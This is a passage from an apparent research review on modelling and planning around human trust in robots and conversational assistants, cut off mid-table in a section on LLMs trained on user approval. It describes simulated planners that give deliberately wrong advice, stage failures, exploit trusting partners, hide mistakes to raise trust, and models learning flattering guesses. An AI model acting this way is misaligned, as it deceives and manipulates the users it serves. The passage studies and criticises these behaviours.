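Chen and colleagues' model, the trust-POMDP, has an augmented state s = (x, θ). The robot can see x, the objects still on the table, but not θ, the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. To learn how trust changes and affects behaviour, they collected data online from 222 people, who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each attempt.

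The trust dynamics have the form

θ_{t+1} ~ N(α_e θ_t + β_e, σ_e)

where e is what just happened, such as the robot lifting a bottle or dropping the glass. Each event has its own straight line from current trust to expected next trust, with some random variation around it. In the fitted model, trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. When the person stepped in, it stayed level or dipped slightly.

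A second pair of equations links trust to intervention. With S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1,

b = S(γθ + η) and P(let the robot try) = S(b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure)

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will manage this object, and γ and η are fitted separately for each kind of object. If a rise in trust lifts b from 0.7 to 0.9, the probability that the person lets the robot try rises only from 0.67 to 0.71 for a bottle, but from 0.35 to 0.86 for the glass.

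A model in which b never changes fitted the data almost as well, with a log-likelihood of −156.40 compared with −153.37 for the trust model (closer to zero is better). The trust model has at least three more parameters, so its slightly better fit is weak evidence that trust is needed to predict what people do.

The experiment is better evidence that planning with trust is useful. The trust-aware robot followed the trust-POMDP and lifted the bottles first and the glass last. The other robot, which Chen and colleagues call myopic, ignored trust and took the glass first because it was worth the most. Neither robot had access to the participants' trust ratings, and neither ever failed. Among 201 online participants, those with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. Among 20 people in the laboratory with a real arm, nobody stopped the trust-aware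 robot from taking the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass. The trust-aware teams earned significantly more in both experiments.

Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes build more trust, so the myopic robot gained a lot of it whenever someone let it take the glass at the start. The trust-aware robot's advantage came largely from leaving the risky object until people were ready to let it try.

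### When less trust is better

The robot in the experiment never failed, so every intervention was a mistake and more trust could only help. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, while stepping in carries no penalty, so a partner who trusts the robot enough to let it try makes the expected result worse.

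They also allowed the simulated robot to fail on purpose, and cut the reward for lifting a bottle to 0.3 so that a deliberate failure lost little reward. The planner's policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person lets the robot take it, the planner infers that trust is high, and the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then the person is wary enough to step in. If the person steps in at the can, trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose.

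A planner that maximises trust rather than reward goes for the glass first, because new partners are the most likely to step in and so never see the robot drop it. If they do see it, they have less trust to lose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged a reward of −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the reward-maximising one. The gap is modest, but maximising trust does not maximise performance, because the team does better if the person trusts the robot less on tasks it does badly.

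No human participant saw a staged failure, although the paper's abstract mentions such failures right after the human experiments. We therefore don't know whether people would respond as the simulation predicts. The model assumes that nobody expects the robot to deceive them, but someone who suspected that it had dropped a bottle deliberately would learn little about its skill from the drop. The staged failures also bring trust closer to the right level for the glass by giving people false evidence about the robot's skill with the bottles. The model uses one number for trust in the whole robot, so it cannot represent trust in its handling of the glass separately from trust in its handling of the bottles.

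### Trust as a running tally

Guo and colleagues use a simpler account of how trust changes, which comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Trust is a number t between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over that interval whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β:

t ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α / (α + β)

One can read α as a tally of good experiences and β as a tally of bad ones. A success adds w^s to α, and a failure adds w^f to β. (The update equation in the 2021 paper has success and failure the wrong way round. Mean trust is α / (α + β), so successes have to go into α, as they do in Guo and Yang's original.)

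The simulations set w^s = 10 and w^f = 20, because earlier experiments had found that failures affect trust more than successes do. If α is 100 and β is 50, mean trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 110/160, or 0.69, and a failure lowers it to 100/170, or 0.59. As the tallies grow, each new experience matters less, and trust settles. For a robot that succeeds with probability r, it settles at

r·w^s / (r·w^s + (1 − r)·w^f)

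With these weights, long-run trust in a robot that is right 90% of the time is 9/11, or about 0.82. Trust can therefore be stable and still be lower than the robot's reliability. It matches reliability at every value of r only if the person weights successes and failures equally.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is fairly good for a model with four parameters per person. But the participants learned after each trial whether the drones had been right.

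### Advice that works backwards

The tally predicts how much a person trusts the robot, but not what a person with little trust will do. Guo and colleagues compare two trust-behaviour models in a simulated search of 15 sites. At each site the robot scans for threats and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. Using the gear takes extra time, and going without it harms the person's health if there is a threat. Given how they weighed lost time against lost health, the gear is worth wearing when the probability of a threat is above about 47%.

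Both models assume that the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to mean trust. Under the disuse model, a person who doesn't follow the advice ignores the robot and relies on a less accurate estimate of the danger made before the mission. Under the reverse-psychology model, such a person does the opposite of the advice.

Suppose the robot's scan shows a probable threat, so the mission goes better if the person wears the gear. The person's trust in the robot is 0.2, and their own estimate of the danger is 0.5. They then put on the gear with the following probability.

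| | Robot advises wearing it | Robot advises leaving it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Disuse | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |

Under disuse, honest advice beats opposite advice by a margin equal to the level of trust, t (0.2 here), so the robot never gains by giving the wrong recommendation. Under reverse psychology, the margin is 2t − 1, which is negative when trust is below one half. A planner that optimizes only for mission performance will then recommend the opposite of the action that best serves the mission.

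The trick also becomes more effective with use. Suppose the trust of 0.2 comes from α = 20 and β = 80. The robot advises leaving the gear off, the person puts it on, and there is a threat inside. The person is safe and can see that the robot was wrong. The failure adds 20 to β, so trust falls to 20/120, or about 0.17, and opposite advice will work with probability 0.83 next time. Honest advice would have raised trust to only 30/110, or about 0.27, so it would still usually fail at the next site. It would take six correct recommendations in a row to bring trust back to one half, and the mission has only 15 sites.

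For this planner, a person who reliably distrusts it is nearly as useful as one who reliably trusts it, because both are predictable. It avoids intermediate levels of trust. In the simulations, it started giving wrong advice even when trust was slightly above one half, because failures count twice as much as successes, so low trust is quicker to reach than high trust.

Guo and colleagues describe the robot as "manipulating" the person, usually in quotation marks. Nobody programmed the robot to mislead, but it does so because it plans on the assumption that people do the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends, and because its reward counts health and time but not trust. When the researchers kept the reward but assumed instead that people ignore a distrusted robot's advice (disuse), the misleading advice disappeared.

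### Exploiting people who do trust the robot

The disuse result depends on the robot and the person having the same goal. Under disuse, the planner recommends the action that best serves the robot's goal. If the person's goal is different, that action may be bad for them, and higher trust makes them more likely to take it.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives an example in which a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Each can carry up to two plates per round. Both gain a point for every plate on the table at the end, but each would rather the other did the carrying. The person doesn't know how much effort carrying takes the robot. If it were common knowledge that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot would carry all four plates, and the robot would score 2.4 and the person 4.

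Instead, the robot brings one plate and stops. A trusting person assumes the robot is doing what is best given its abilities, concludes that carrying must be hard for it, and fetches two more. The robot's score rises to 2.8 and the person's falls to 2. The person now estimates the difficulty of carrying for the robot at 0.67, when the true figure is 0.2. A fully rational person who already had good reason to think that carrying was easy for the robot would not be misled, but a trusting one would.

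Rewarding the robot for gaining trust would not fix this, because the robot benefits from being trusted. Losey and Sadigh think the behaviour could be useful in assistive robots that need to keep people active when they might otherwise leave everything to the machine. But their robot gets people to do more by misleading them about what it can do.

### Paying the robot to gain trust

For the robot that profits from distrust, Guo and colleagues propose adding a bonus to the mission reward:

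R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) · 1(A_k)

R_m(k) is the mission reward at site k, and 1(A_k) equals 1 if the robot's action there increases trust and 0 otherwise. The weight on this trust bonus, λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)), falls from about 30 at the first site to almost 0 at the fifteenth, so the robot has a reason to build trust early and use it later. With the bonus, the planner gave honest advice in most states when several sites remained, but at the last site it still misled anyone who distrusted it.

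The table shows average scores from 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot was accurate and trust started low, at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Planner assumes | Reward | Score if people do the opposite | Score if people ignore the robot | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Mission only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| Reverse psychology | Mission plus trust bonus | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
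| Disuse | Mission only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people really do the opposite, misleading them gets the best score, and the bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points. If they merely ignore a robot they distrust, the team scores 98 points lower with the misleading planner than with one that assumes disuse, and the bonus recovers about half of that loss. Even with the bonus, trust ends barely above where it started. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the score with people who do the opposite, from −798 to −801, and raised final trust from 0.60 to 0.63.

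The bonus works as well as it does because the simulation counts a gain in trust (the event A_k) whenever the robot's recommendation matches the actual presence or absence of a threat, so the robot is rewarded for being right. Outside the simulation, a designer would have to measure trust through ratings or compliance, which can also rise because the robot is charming, sounds certain or hides its mistakes. A bonus for those increases would give the robot a reason to do all three. The formula also still gives the bonus when trust is already too high, such as when someone trusts an 80% reliable robot at 0.95.

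### Later versions

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to limit the mission reward a robot loses because of such a bonus. They give each trust state s a score Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the robot's reward when it moves the person from s to s′. When these bonuses are summed over N rounds with the discount factor γ, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), so the total depends only on where trust starts and ends. They prove that if the possible final scores differ by at most ε / γ^N, the robot loses at most ε of expected mission reward.

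In their simulation, people again do the opposite when trust is low. With ε = 0 the planner misleads them, and with ε = 300 it is honest in most states. But at ε = 300 it also assigns a higher total value to starting with a distrustful person than with a trusting one, apparently because there is more trust left to gain. This could give the planner an incentive to lower trust first, if it is able to.

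The same method can reward the robot for moving trust towards a chosen level instead of for raising it. A designer could set that level to match the robot's actual reliability, which would remove the incentive to push trust too high. Guo, Yang and Shi describe this option but simulate only the version that raises trust.

*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) adds a theory of mind, meaning that the robot reasons about what the person believes about it. In a simplified version of the card game Cheat, an opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, and the robot advises its partner whether to call the bluff. The robot knows if the opponent is cheating, but the partner doesn't know that it knows. If the partner calls, the cards are turned over and show whether the advice was right. Otherwise they stay face down and trust doesn't change.

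Yu and colleagues trained one policy for team performance alone, another with a constant reward for trust, and a third, ToP-ToM, whose reward includes trust only when trust is below one half. They then counted how often each policy successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful partner.

| Policy | Opponent cheating, so the cards expose the bad advice | Opponent honest, so the cards stay face down |
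|---|---|---|
| Team performance only | 3,484 | 454 |
| Constant trust reward | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 |

Rewarding trust cut misleading advice by more than half, from 3,938 instances to 1,660. But 88% of the remaining instances were ones the partner would never find out about, compared with 12% under the policy that ignored trust. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance between trust and performance. The result also shows that a robot can protect a person's trust by misleading them only when they won't find out. ToP-ToM's advice led the partner to the right decision only slightly more often than random advice did, 63% of the time versus 61%.

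### What happened with real people

These misleading policies all come from simulations in which the human partner does the opposite of what a distrusted robot recommends. Guo and colleagues cite psychological research on reverse psychology between people, but people may well respond differently to a machine they distrust.

The nearest human experiment is reported in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022). In it, 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with a planner that received a trust bonus and assumed reverse psychology, meaning that people who distrusted its advice would do the opposite. The Beta model predicted trust ratings with a typical error of 0.13, worse than in the drone study. It did well for people whose trust followed the robot's performance and for "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout,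 but poorly for "oscillators", whose trust swung rapidly. The experiment did not compare the planner with another one. It also fitted only trust ratings, so it cannot show whether distrustful participants did the opposite of the advice.

The same researchers then dropped the assumption. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, introduced what they call the bounded-rationality disuse model:

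P(person does what the robot recommends) = t + (1 − t) · q

A person who sets the advice aside still chooses the recommended option with probability q, which increases with how good that option looks to them. "Bounded rationality" here means only that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The model includes no mental shortcuts that a robot could exploit, apart from trust itself. Bhat and colleagues argue that this model removes the manipulation problem without a trust bonus, as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

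In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) had 24 students each complete three missions of 40 sites with robots built on this model. One robot kept its own fixed balance between saving time and protecting health. Another learned the student's balance from their choices, but used it only to predict those choices. The third learned the student's balance and adopted it as its own.

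| | Fixed values | Learns the student's values | Learns and adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| Team performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Trust and the amount of advice followed differed significantly between the robots, but performance did not, even though the performance score weighted time and health by each student's stated preference. Students still felt that they performed better with the third robot. Bhat and colleagues think that the students had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whichever robot advised them, and that the third robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

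The extra trust is defensible, since a robot that shares a person's goals is more likely to serve them. But the result shows that agreeing with people can raise their trust by half without a detectable improvement in outcomes, though a study of 24 students could easily have missed a small one. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an extended version with 54 participants, found that adapting to the individual did not raise trust when the robot started with a good estimate of what people generally value.

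Two more recent studies examined related questions with human participants. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated hidden trust states from the behaviour of 16 people online, and found a 0.94 probability that a participant began with low trust. One suggested reason is that participants had watched the robot fail in practice trials. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested whether a robot's expressions could repair trust after failures in 30 people, most of them from one university, and recommends that future studies follow trust over days or weeks. Neither study tests the planner that expects people to do the opposite, so the evidence for its misleading policy still comes only from simulated people.

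### From search sites to conversations

The general structure and the warning about the user model both apply to a conversational assistant. If a planner for Ana's assistant assumed that she does the opposite of what the assistant recommends, and its reward left out trust, it could learn to recommend a flat to get her to turn it down. Before releasing such a planner, developers could test it against several user models, as Guo and colleagues did, to see what it does when its assumption is wrong.

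But a recommendation has an "opposite" only when there are two options. If Ana asks how to word a letter to her landlord, the assistant's draft has no single opposite. Even in the search task, Bhat and colleagues expect difficulty with more than two actions, because people may settle for a good enough option, making it hard to tell whether the advice succeeded.

The larger difference is that people can usually see whether a robot has succeeded. The search team finds out at every site whether there was a threat, and the Beta model cannot be updated without this information. Guo and Yang mention a case closer to conversation, in which a home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved, and the person discovers the error only on arriving at the surgery. Ana may never find out, even that late, whether the advice about forgiving her sister was wrong. In *Cognitive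 Trust in HRI* (2025), a robot recommended answers to test questions, and participants never learned whether it, or they, had been right. The study's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that participants trusted the robot partly because it was attentive, since they could not judge its accuracy.

The Beta model can show how much unnoticed errors affect trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's assistant is right 70% of the time and that she gives successes and failures the weights from the simulations, 10 and 20. If she noticed every error, her trust would settle at 7/13, or about 0.54. If she notices only one error in three and counts the others as good advice, the assistant seems to her to be right 90% of the time, and her trust settles at about 0.82. An assistant rewarded for gaining trust could therefore raise hers from 0.54 to 0.82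 by making its mistakes harder to spot, without correcting any of them.

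## Dialogue systems that estimate rapport and trust

Researchers have built dialogue systems around hidden user states since at least 2001, when the hidden state was a single number for closeness. Trust is hard to estimate from dialogue because the system usually has only the user's words, and a user who is polite or in a hurry may write the same words at any level of trust. By contrast, a planner for a robot arm can revise its estimate of the user's trust each time the arm lifts or drops something.

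### An estate agent that talks about the weather

Bickmore and Cassell's *Relational Agents* described REA (short for "Real Estate Agent"), an animated, life-sized character on a projection screen that interviewed prospective home buyers. REA had to ask about bedrooms, and eventually about money, to find out what sort of home the user wanted.

Bickmore and Cassell treat a stranger's question about money as a threat to "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the image of themselves that people try to keep up in company. A topic threatens face when it is much more personal than the relationship so far would suggest. Bickmore and Cassell therefore gave every topic a minimum level of closeness, and REA could raise a topic only once its estimate of closeness reached that level. The estimate combined familiarity (how personal the exchange had become) with solidarity (how like-minded REA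 and the user were). If closeness was too low for finance, REA could chat about the weather or the laboratory, or tell a story about real estate, until it was high enough.

Closeness was one of several factors in REA's choice of what to do next. Each possible move was a node in a network, and a move gained activation if it stayed on topic, concerned things the user probably knew about or helped to complete the interview. REA made a move once its activation passed a threshold and its preconditions held. It could also plan a gradual change of topic, such as from the weather to Boston's weather and then to Boston's property market. The designers could make REA more polite or more focused on the task by adjusting a few weights.

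In POMDP terms, REA had a transition function for closeness but hardly any observation function. For many small-talk moves, the program ignored the content of the user's reply and continued after any response. If REA remarked on the weather, the conversation would have continued whether the user laughed or said "I hate talking to machines." REA's estimate of closeness therefore probably reflected how much small talk it had made more than how the user felt.

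In the experiment, each user talked to one of two agents, and the researchers then assessed the user's trust. Small talk raised trust among users inclined to extroversion. *Negotiated Collusion* (Cassell and Bickmore, 2003), a longer account, adds that for users with particular personality traits, small talk also affected how knowledgeable and credible the agent seemed, and how well they felt it knew them, even though the system discarded much of what they told it. Because the same small talk affects some users and not others, a single transition function for all users would be wrong.

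Cassell and Bickmore argue that a system should model the user's judgement of it as well as the user's goals and knowledge. They track four dimensions of a relationship: familiarity, solidarity, power and liking. In their model, trust results from these four, so a system can raise it by influencing them. In the trust-POMDP for the table-clearing robot, trust is instead the hidden state.

Small talk can also be useful for the task. Cassell and Bickmore reproduce an interview in which a human estate agent asks two clients with the same surname whether they are related. They are newlyweds expecting a baby in May. After a few friendly questions, the agent asks whether they want the house before the baby arrives. The chat has made the clients feel closer to her, and she has also learned their deadline.

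### PUMA and expected free energy

Unlike REA, PUMA updates its estimate from what the user says. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built it for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking. Its hidden state is the client's readiness to change rather than trust or rapport, though the same method could track trust. Readiness has three stages: precontemplation (the client sees no problem), contemplation (the client sees one but has no plan) and preparation (the client is making a plan).

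PUMA has a transition model and an observation model, like any POMDP. A language model keeps both as lists of short rules about this client, and adds, edits or drops rules after each turn. In theory, PUMA then chooses its new belief q about the client's stage s by minimising

KL(q ‖ predicted belief) − E_q[log p(o | s)]

where o is what the client has just said. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new belief departs from what PUMA predicted before the client spoke. The second rewards beliefs that make the client's words likely. If q can be any distribution, the minimum is exactly the result of Bayes' rule.

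The implementation uses a cruder method, a weighted average that puts 65% of the weight on the reading of the latest message and 35% on the earlier prediction. If there are only two stages and both sources give contemplation a probability of 0.8, the average is still 0.8. Bayes' rule would give 0.94, because the two would count as independent evidence for the same stage.

To choose what to do next, PUMA scores each action by its expected free energy, G, and takes the action with the lowest score:

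G(a) = E[H(q(s′ | o′, a))] + E[−log p_pref(o′)]

Here s′ is the client's next state and o′ the client's next reply, which PUMA has to predict. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the system is sure and, with two states, reaches 0.69 when both are equally likely. The first term is the uncertainty PUMA expects to remain after the client replies. The second term depends on p_pref, a distribution that the designer chooses so that desirable replies have high probability. The less probable a reply is under p_pref, the more this term penalizes it.

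As an example with invented numbers, suppose PUMA tracked Ana's emotional reliance on her assistant instead of her readiness to change. Tonight PUMA can either invite her to talk again tomorrow or suggest that she call a friend. Tomorrow it will observe only whether she opens the app, which she does with probability 0.9 if she is reliant and 0.2 if she is not. PUMA's designer wants her to open the app, so the designer sets p_pref to 0.9 for opening it and 0.1 for not opening it.

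| | Invite her to talk | Suggest a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she is reliant tomorrow | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Probability that she opens the app | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| First term: uncertainty left afterwards | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Second term: cost of unwanted replies | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Expected free energy | 0.94 | 1.66 |

The assistant invites her to talk. Both terms favour the invitation, but the first does so for a questionable reason. Luo and colleagues describe it as favouring actions that help the system learn about the user. The amount learned is the uncertainty before the action minus the uncertainty after it, which is 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19 for the invitation and 0.67 − 0.41 = 0.26 for suggesting the friend. The assistant would therefore learn more by suggesting the friend.

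The ranking reverses because Luo and colleagues leave prior uncertainty out of their formula, arguing that it hardly differs between actions. This is reasonable if the actions have little effect on the user. If they steer her strongly in different directions, the shortened formula also gives higher scores to actions that make her predictable, much as the simulated search robot favored a partner who reliably distrusted it over one who wavered.

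It is unclear how much this arithmetic affects what PUMA says to the client. The settings list weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for the two terms, but the prompt that Luo and colleagues published for choosing an action contains no entropies. A language model receives the current stage and the rules so far, and must decide what PUMA still needs to learn about the client, what would best move the client toward change, and which action PUMA has not just used.

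### PUMA's results

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on profiles from CAMI, a set of 38 counselling clients, with a language model playing the clients. All the simulated clients started in precontemplation, so they could improve by at most two stages. The table compares PUMA with DIIR, the strongest of the other systems on most measures, using two underlying language models.

| | DIIR, Qwen3-8B | PUMA, Qwen3-8B | DIIR, Llama-3.1-8B | PUMA, Llama-3.1-8B |
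|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement in stages | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.17 | 1.76 |
| Clients who reached preparation | 52% | 76% | 59% | 83% |
| Average number of turns | 13.1 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 10.7 |

In one simulated session, a parent who smokes is unsure about giving their child an asthma inhaler. DIIR keeps asking how the parent feels about the inhaler and makes no progress in 20 turns. PUMA asks what would make the parent feel more ready. The answer reveals a worry about side effects, so PUMA gives information about them. It then turns the conversation to second-hand smoke, and the parent soon asks for help quitting.

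Planning accounts for only part of PUMA's advantage. The Qwen version still improved clients by 1.35 stages without the transition and observation models as input and without expected free energy, so about half of its lead over DIIR did not come from planning. A language model judge rated PUMA's counselling quality at 4.37 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.85 for the human counsellors in the original sessions. These scores may reflect the kind of text that language models rate highly more than the quality of the counselling.

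The simulated clients also follow rules that suit a system like PUMA. Each client profile contains sentences about the client's beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans. A client leaves precontemplation once the counsellor has touched on at least 30% of these sentences, as judged by similarity of wording. The client moves to preparation when a readiness score passes a threshold, which is 0.5 by default, and finding a new acceptable plan adds 0.5 to the score. A counsellor that keeps discovering new topics from the profile will do well under these rules, but a real smoker might hear all the right topics and keep smoking. Luo and colleagues use the simulator only to compare systems and do not claim that the results show clinical effectiveness.

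### Trust in Mind2Dialogue's training data

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, include trust in the hidden state explicitly, but they use the state to produce training data instead of to plan a live conversation. Each turn of a simulated conversation has three steps, all of which GPT-4o-mini carries out:

1. It updates a written record of the simulated user's mental state in light of the conversation so far.
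2. It writes the user's next message from that record.
3. Playing an assistant that the researchers call the Oracle, it reads both the conversation and the record, and replies.

The researchers then train a smaller model, the student, to produce the Oracle's replies from only the user's profile and the conversation. The student has no access to the record during or after training.

The record covers the user's values, long-term goals, mood and current concerns, and what has happened in the conversation. It also includes how much the user currently trusts the assistant and what raised or lowered that trust. After each reply, the simulated user notes whether confidence in the assistant went up, down or stayed the same, and why. For Ana, an entry might read: "Confidence lowered because the notice period was wrong. Wants to see the source before she writes to the landlord." The Oracle could then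 offer the source before she asks. Its instructions are to serve the user's long-term goals rather than merely cater to preferences, and they don't include raising trust.

A student that cannot see the record can only learn what the Oracle does on average. If y is a reply, x what the student can see and s the hidden state, the student that fits the training data best follows

q̄(y | x) = Σₛ q(s | x) · q(y | x, s)

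Suppose many simulated users write "OK, thanks" after similar conversations. In three-quarters of cases, trust is intact and the Oracle says goodbye. In the rest, trust has dropped and the Oracle offers a source. The student will learn to offer a source a quarter of the time. If some users hinted at doubt in earlier messages, the student can learn to offer the source mainly to them.

Wang and colleagues trained student models from three open models on 8,244 examples: 3,312 dialogue turns, with the rest being questions and answers about the simulated users. The table shows the change in percentage points on some of their tests. PrefEval measures whether a model follows preferences the user revealed earlier. PersonaMem-v2 tests whether it picks up implicit preferences, and BigToM tests whether it can infer what a character in a story believes and will do.

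| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, writing a reply | +33.4 | +40.9 | +26.6 |
| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice | +10.0 | +13.6 | +10.2 |
| BigToM, beliefs | +13.0 | +24.8 | −8.2 |
| BigToM, actions | +7.5 | +17.8 | −7.0 |

The gains in personalisation are large and consistent, though the trained Qwen model's 56.8% on PrefEval is far below the 90.8% that GPT-5-mini scored without this training. The dialogues seem to matter most for writing replies. Llama scored 66.0% on PrefEval after training on the dialogues alone, but 22.7% after training on the questions and answers alone, slightly worse than with no training. OLMo got better at tailoring replies to users but worse at reasoning about what people believe, so a model that personalises well does not necessarily understand people better.

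None of these tests measures whether a model can estimate how much a user trusts it. The results also don't show that the trust entries in the record contributed anything, because Wang and colleagues varied the amount and type of training data but did not test the record with individual parts removed. They state that the entries control a simulation and do not measure a real user's mind.

### How to check an estimate of a hidden state

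Researchers usually check a state estimate against labels from human annotators. PUMA correctly identified the client's current stage in 68.9% of 427 turns from CAMI. A plain prompt containing the whole conversation was correct in 66.7%, a difference of about nine turns. PUMA also predicted the stage at the next turn with 71.7% accuracy, but a program that always predicted "no change" might also score well if clients seldom change stage.

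Agreement with annotators shows that a system can apply a labelling scheme, but not that the scheme describes anything in the user. Under PUMA's instructions, tentative planning, with phrases such as "I'll try", counts as preparation. If annotators follow a similar rule, they and the system will both put a client who says "I'll try to cut down" in that stage. But the client may have said it to end an uncomfortable conversation, with no intention of changing, in which case both labels would be wrong.

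Luo and colleagues also tested PUMA on AnnoMI, which contains 133 transcripts of real counselling sessions. PUMA matched 63.9% of the current labels and 53.2% of the next ones, compared with 60.2% and 43.0% for the better of two plain prompts. They take this as evidence that the approach carries over to other labelling schemes. But AnnoMI's labels classify the client's statements as favouring change, resisting it or neither, so they describe speech rather than a person's hidden condition. Since PUMA can fit both kinds of label, its accuracy is little evidence that either kind corresponds to a lasting state in the client.

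The human check on Mind2Dialogue's data has a similar limit. Annotators approved 1,216 of 1,240 simulated conversations, partly for consistency between the replies and the recorded states. This shows that the simulations are coherent, as training data needs to be, but not that they match the states and replies of real users.

Asking users about their trust is better than relying on annotators, because users know feelings that no annotator can see. But people may give a polite answer, and two people who feel the same may choose different numbers on a scale. Asking can also change how much users trust the assistant. If it asks Ana every evening how much she trusts it, she may start to wonder why and go back to checking its advice.

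Predicting what users do later is the strictest of the three checks, if the prediction is about behaviour and not another label. For PUMA, this would mean testing whether clients it placed in preparation later smoked less than those it placed in contemplation. For Ana's assistant, it would mean predicting whether she checks the next answer or acts on advice that could lose her the flat.

Even a successful prediction would not settle whether the estimate measures a state in the user. An estimate computed from a transcript contains no information that the transcript lacks, so a good enough model could predict Ana's behaviour from the transcript without a trust variable. The variable would be justified only if it summarised the transcript well. A single number from Ana's first two weeks might predict whether she checks answers, follows risky advice and shares private matters nearly as well as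 the full transcript does. If the developers then made the assistant's errors easier to spot and all three behaviours shifted as the number predicted, it would be reasonable to say that the number measures something in Ana. Neither PUMA nor Mind2Dialogue has been tested this way with real users, and even the robot experiments, which had trust ratings and visible successes, gave only weak evidence that a trust variable was needed.

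### The same estimate for opposite purposes

Suppose the assistant estimates Ana's reliance on it accurately. In the earlier example, the designer wanted her to open the app the next day, and the assistant invited her to talk. Another designer, who worries that she relies on it too much, swaps the preferred probabilities to 0.1 for opening the app and 0.9 for not opening it, but leaves the belief about Ana, the transition model and the observation model unchanged. The expected free energy is now 2.08 for inviting her to talk and 1.57 for suggesting a call to a friend, so the assistant chooses the lower value and suggests that she ring a friend. The two products would score the same on any test of how well they estimate her state.

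Around the time of REA, researchers were testing relationship-building computers for different purposes. Cassell and Bickmore cite an earlier experiment by Moon (1998) in which a computer gave users more and more information about itself and invited them to do the same. Users found it more attractive, told it more intimate things and became more likely to buy a product from it. MIT Media Lab described follow-up work to REA that used a relationship-building agent as a fitness adviser to study whether the relationship helped people keep to an exercise programme.

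A system can also show signs of trustworthiness without being trustworthy. In an article on building those signs into computer interfaces, Cassell and Bickmore write that for actual trustworthiness "your morals can really be your only guide". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that systems designed to infer users' goals, beliefs and feelings could be used for targeted persuasion or to create dependency. They did not evaluate their models for manipulation.

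Mind2Dialogue's records are especially versatile because they include the reasons trust changed. For example, an entry might record that Ana lost confidence because the assistant gave her the wrong notice period. A developer could use that entry to improve the assistant's legal sources, and a planner rewarded for trust could use it to learn which kinds of mistake she notices.

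## Language models trained on user approval

PUMA and Mind2Dialogue both keep a written record of what the user thinks or feels. A language model can learn to move users' trust and liking without any such record if its developer trains it on their approval. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. The simplest version of that update moves the model's parameters in the direction

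r · ∇ log π(reply | conversation)

Here π is the probability that the model gives this reply, ∇ marks the direction that raises that probability fastest, and r is the reward. If r comes from a thumbs-up, it is the same whether Ana liked the answer because it was right or because it flattered her.

Suppose Ana gives a thumbs-up to 60% of correct, plain answers about her rental contract, 70% of wrong answers that compliment her careful reading, and 30% of replies that admit to not knowing. She approves of so many wrong answers because she seldom spots the mistakes. When the model doesn't know the answer, it is much more likely to get a thumbs-up for a flattering guess than for admitting that it doesn't know. Training on these ratings will reinforce such guesses, and Ana will come to trust the assistant more than she should.

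### Four kinds of simulated conversation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is an early demonstration of how far this can go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings.

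| Environment | The user's situation | What earns good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
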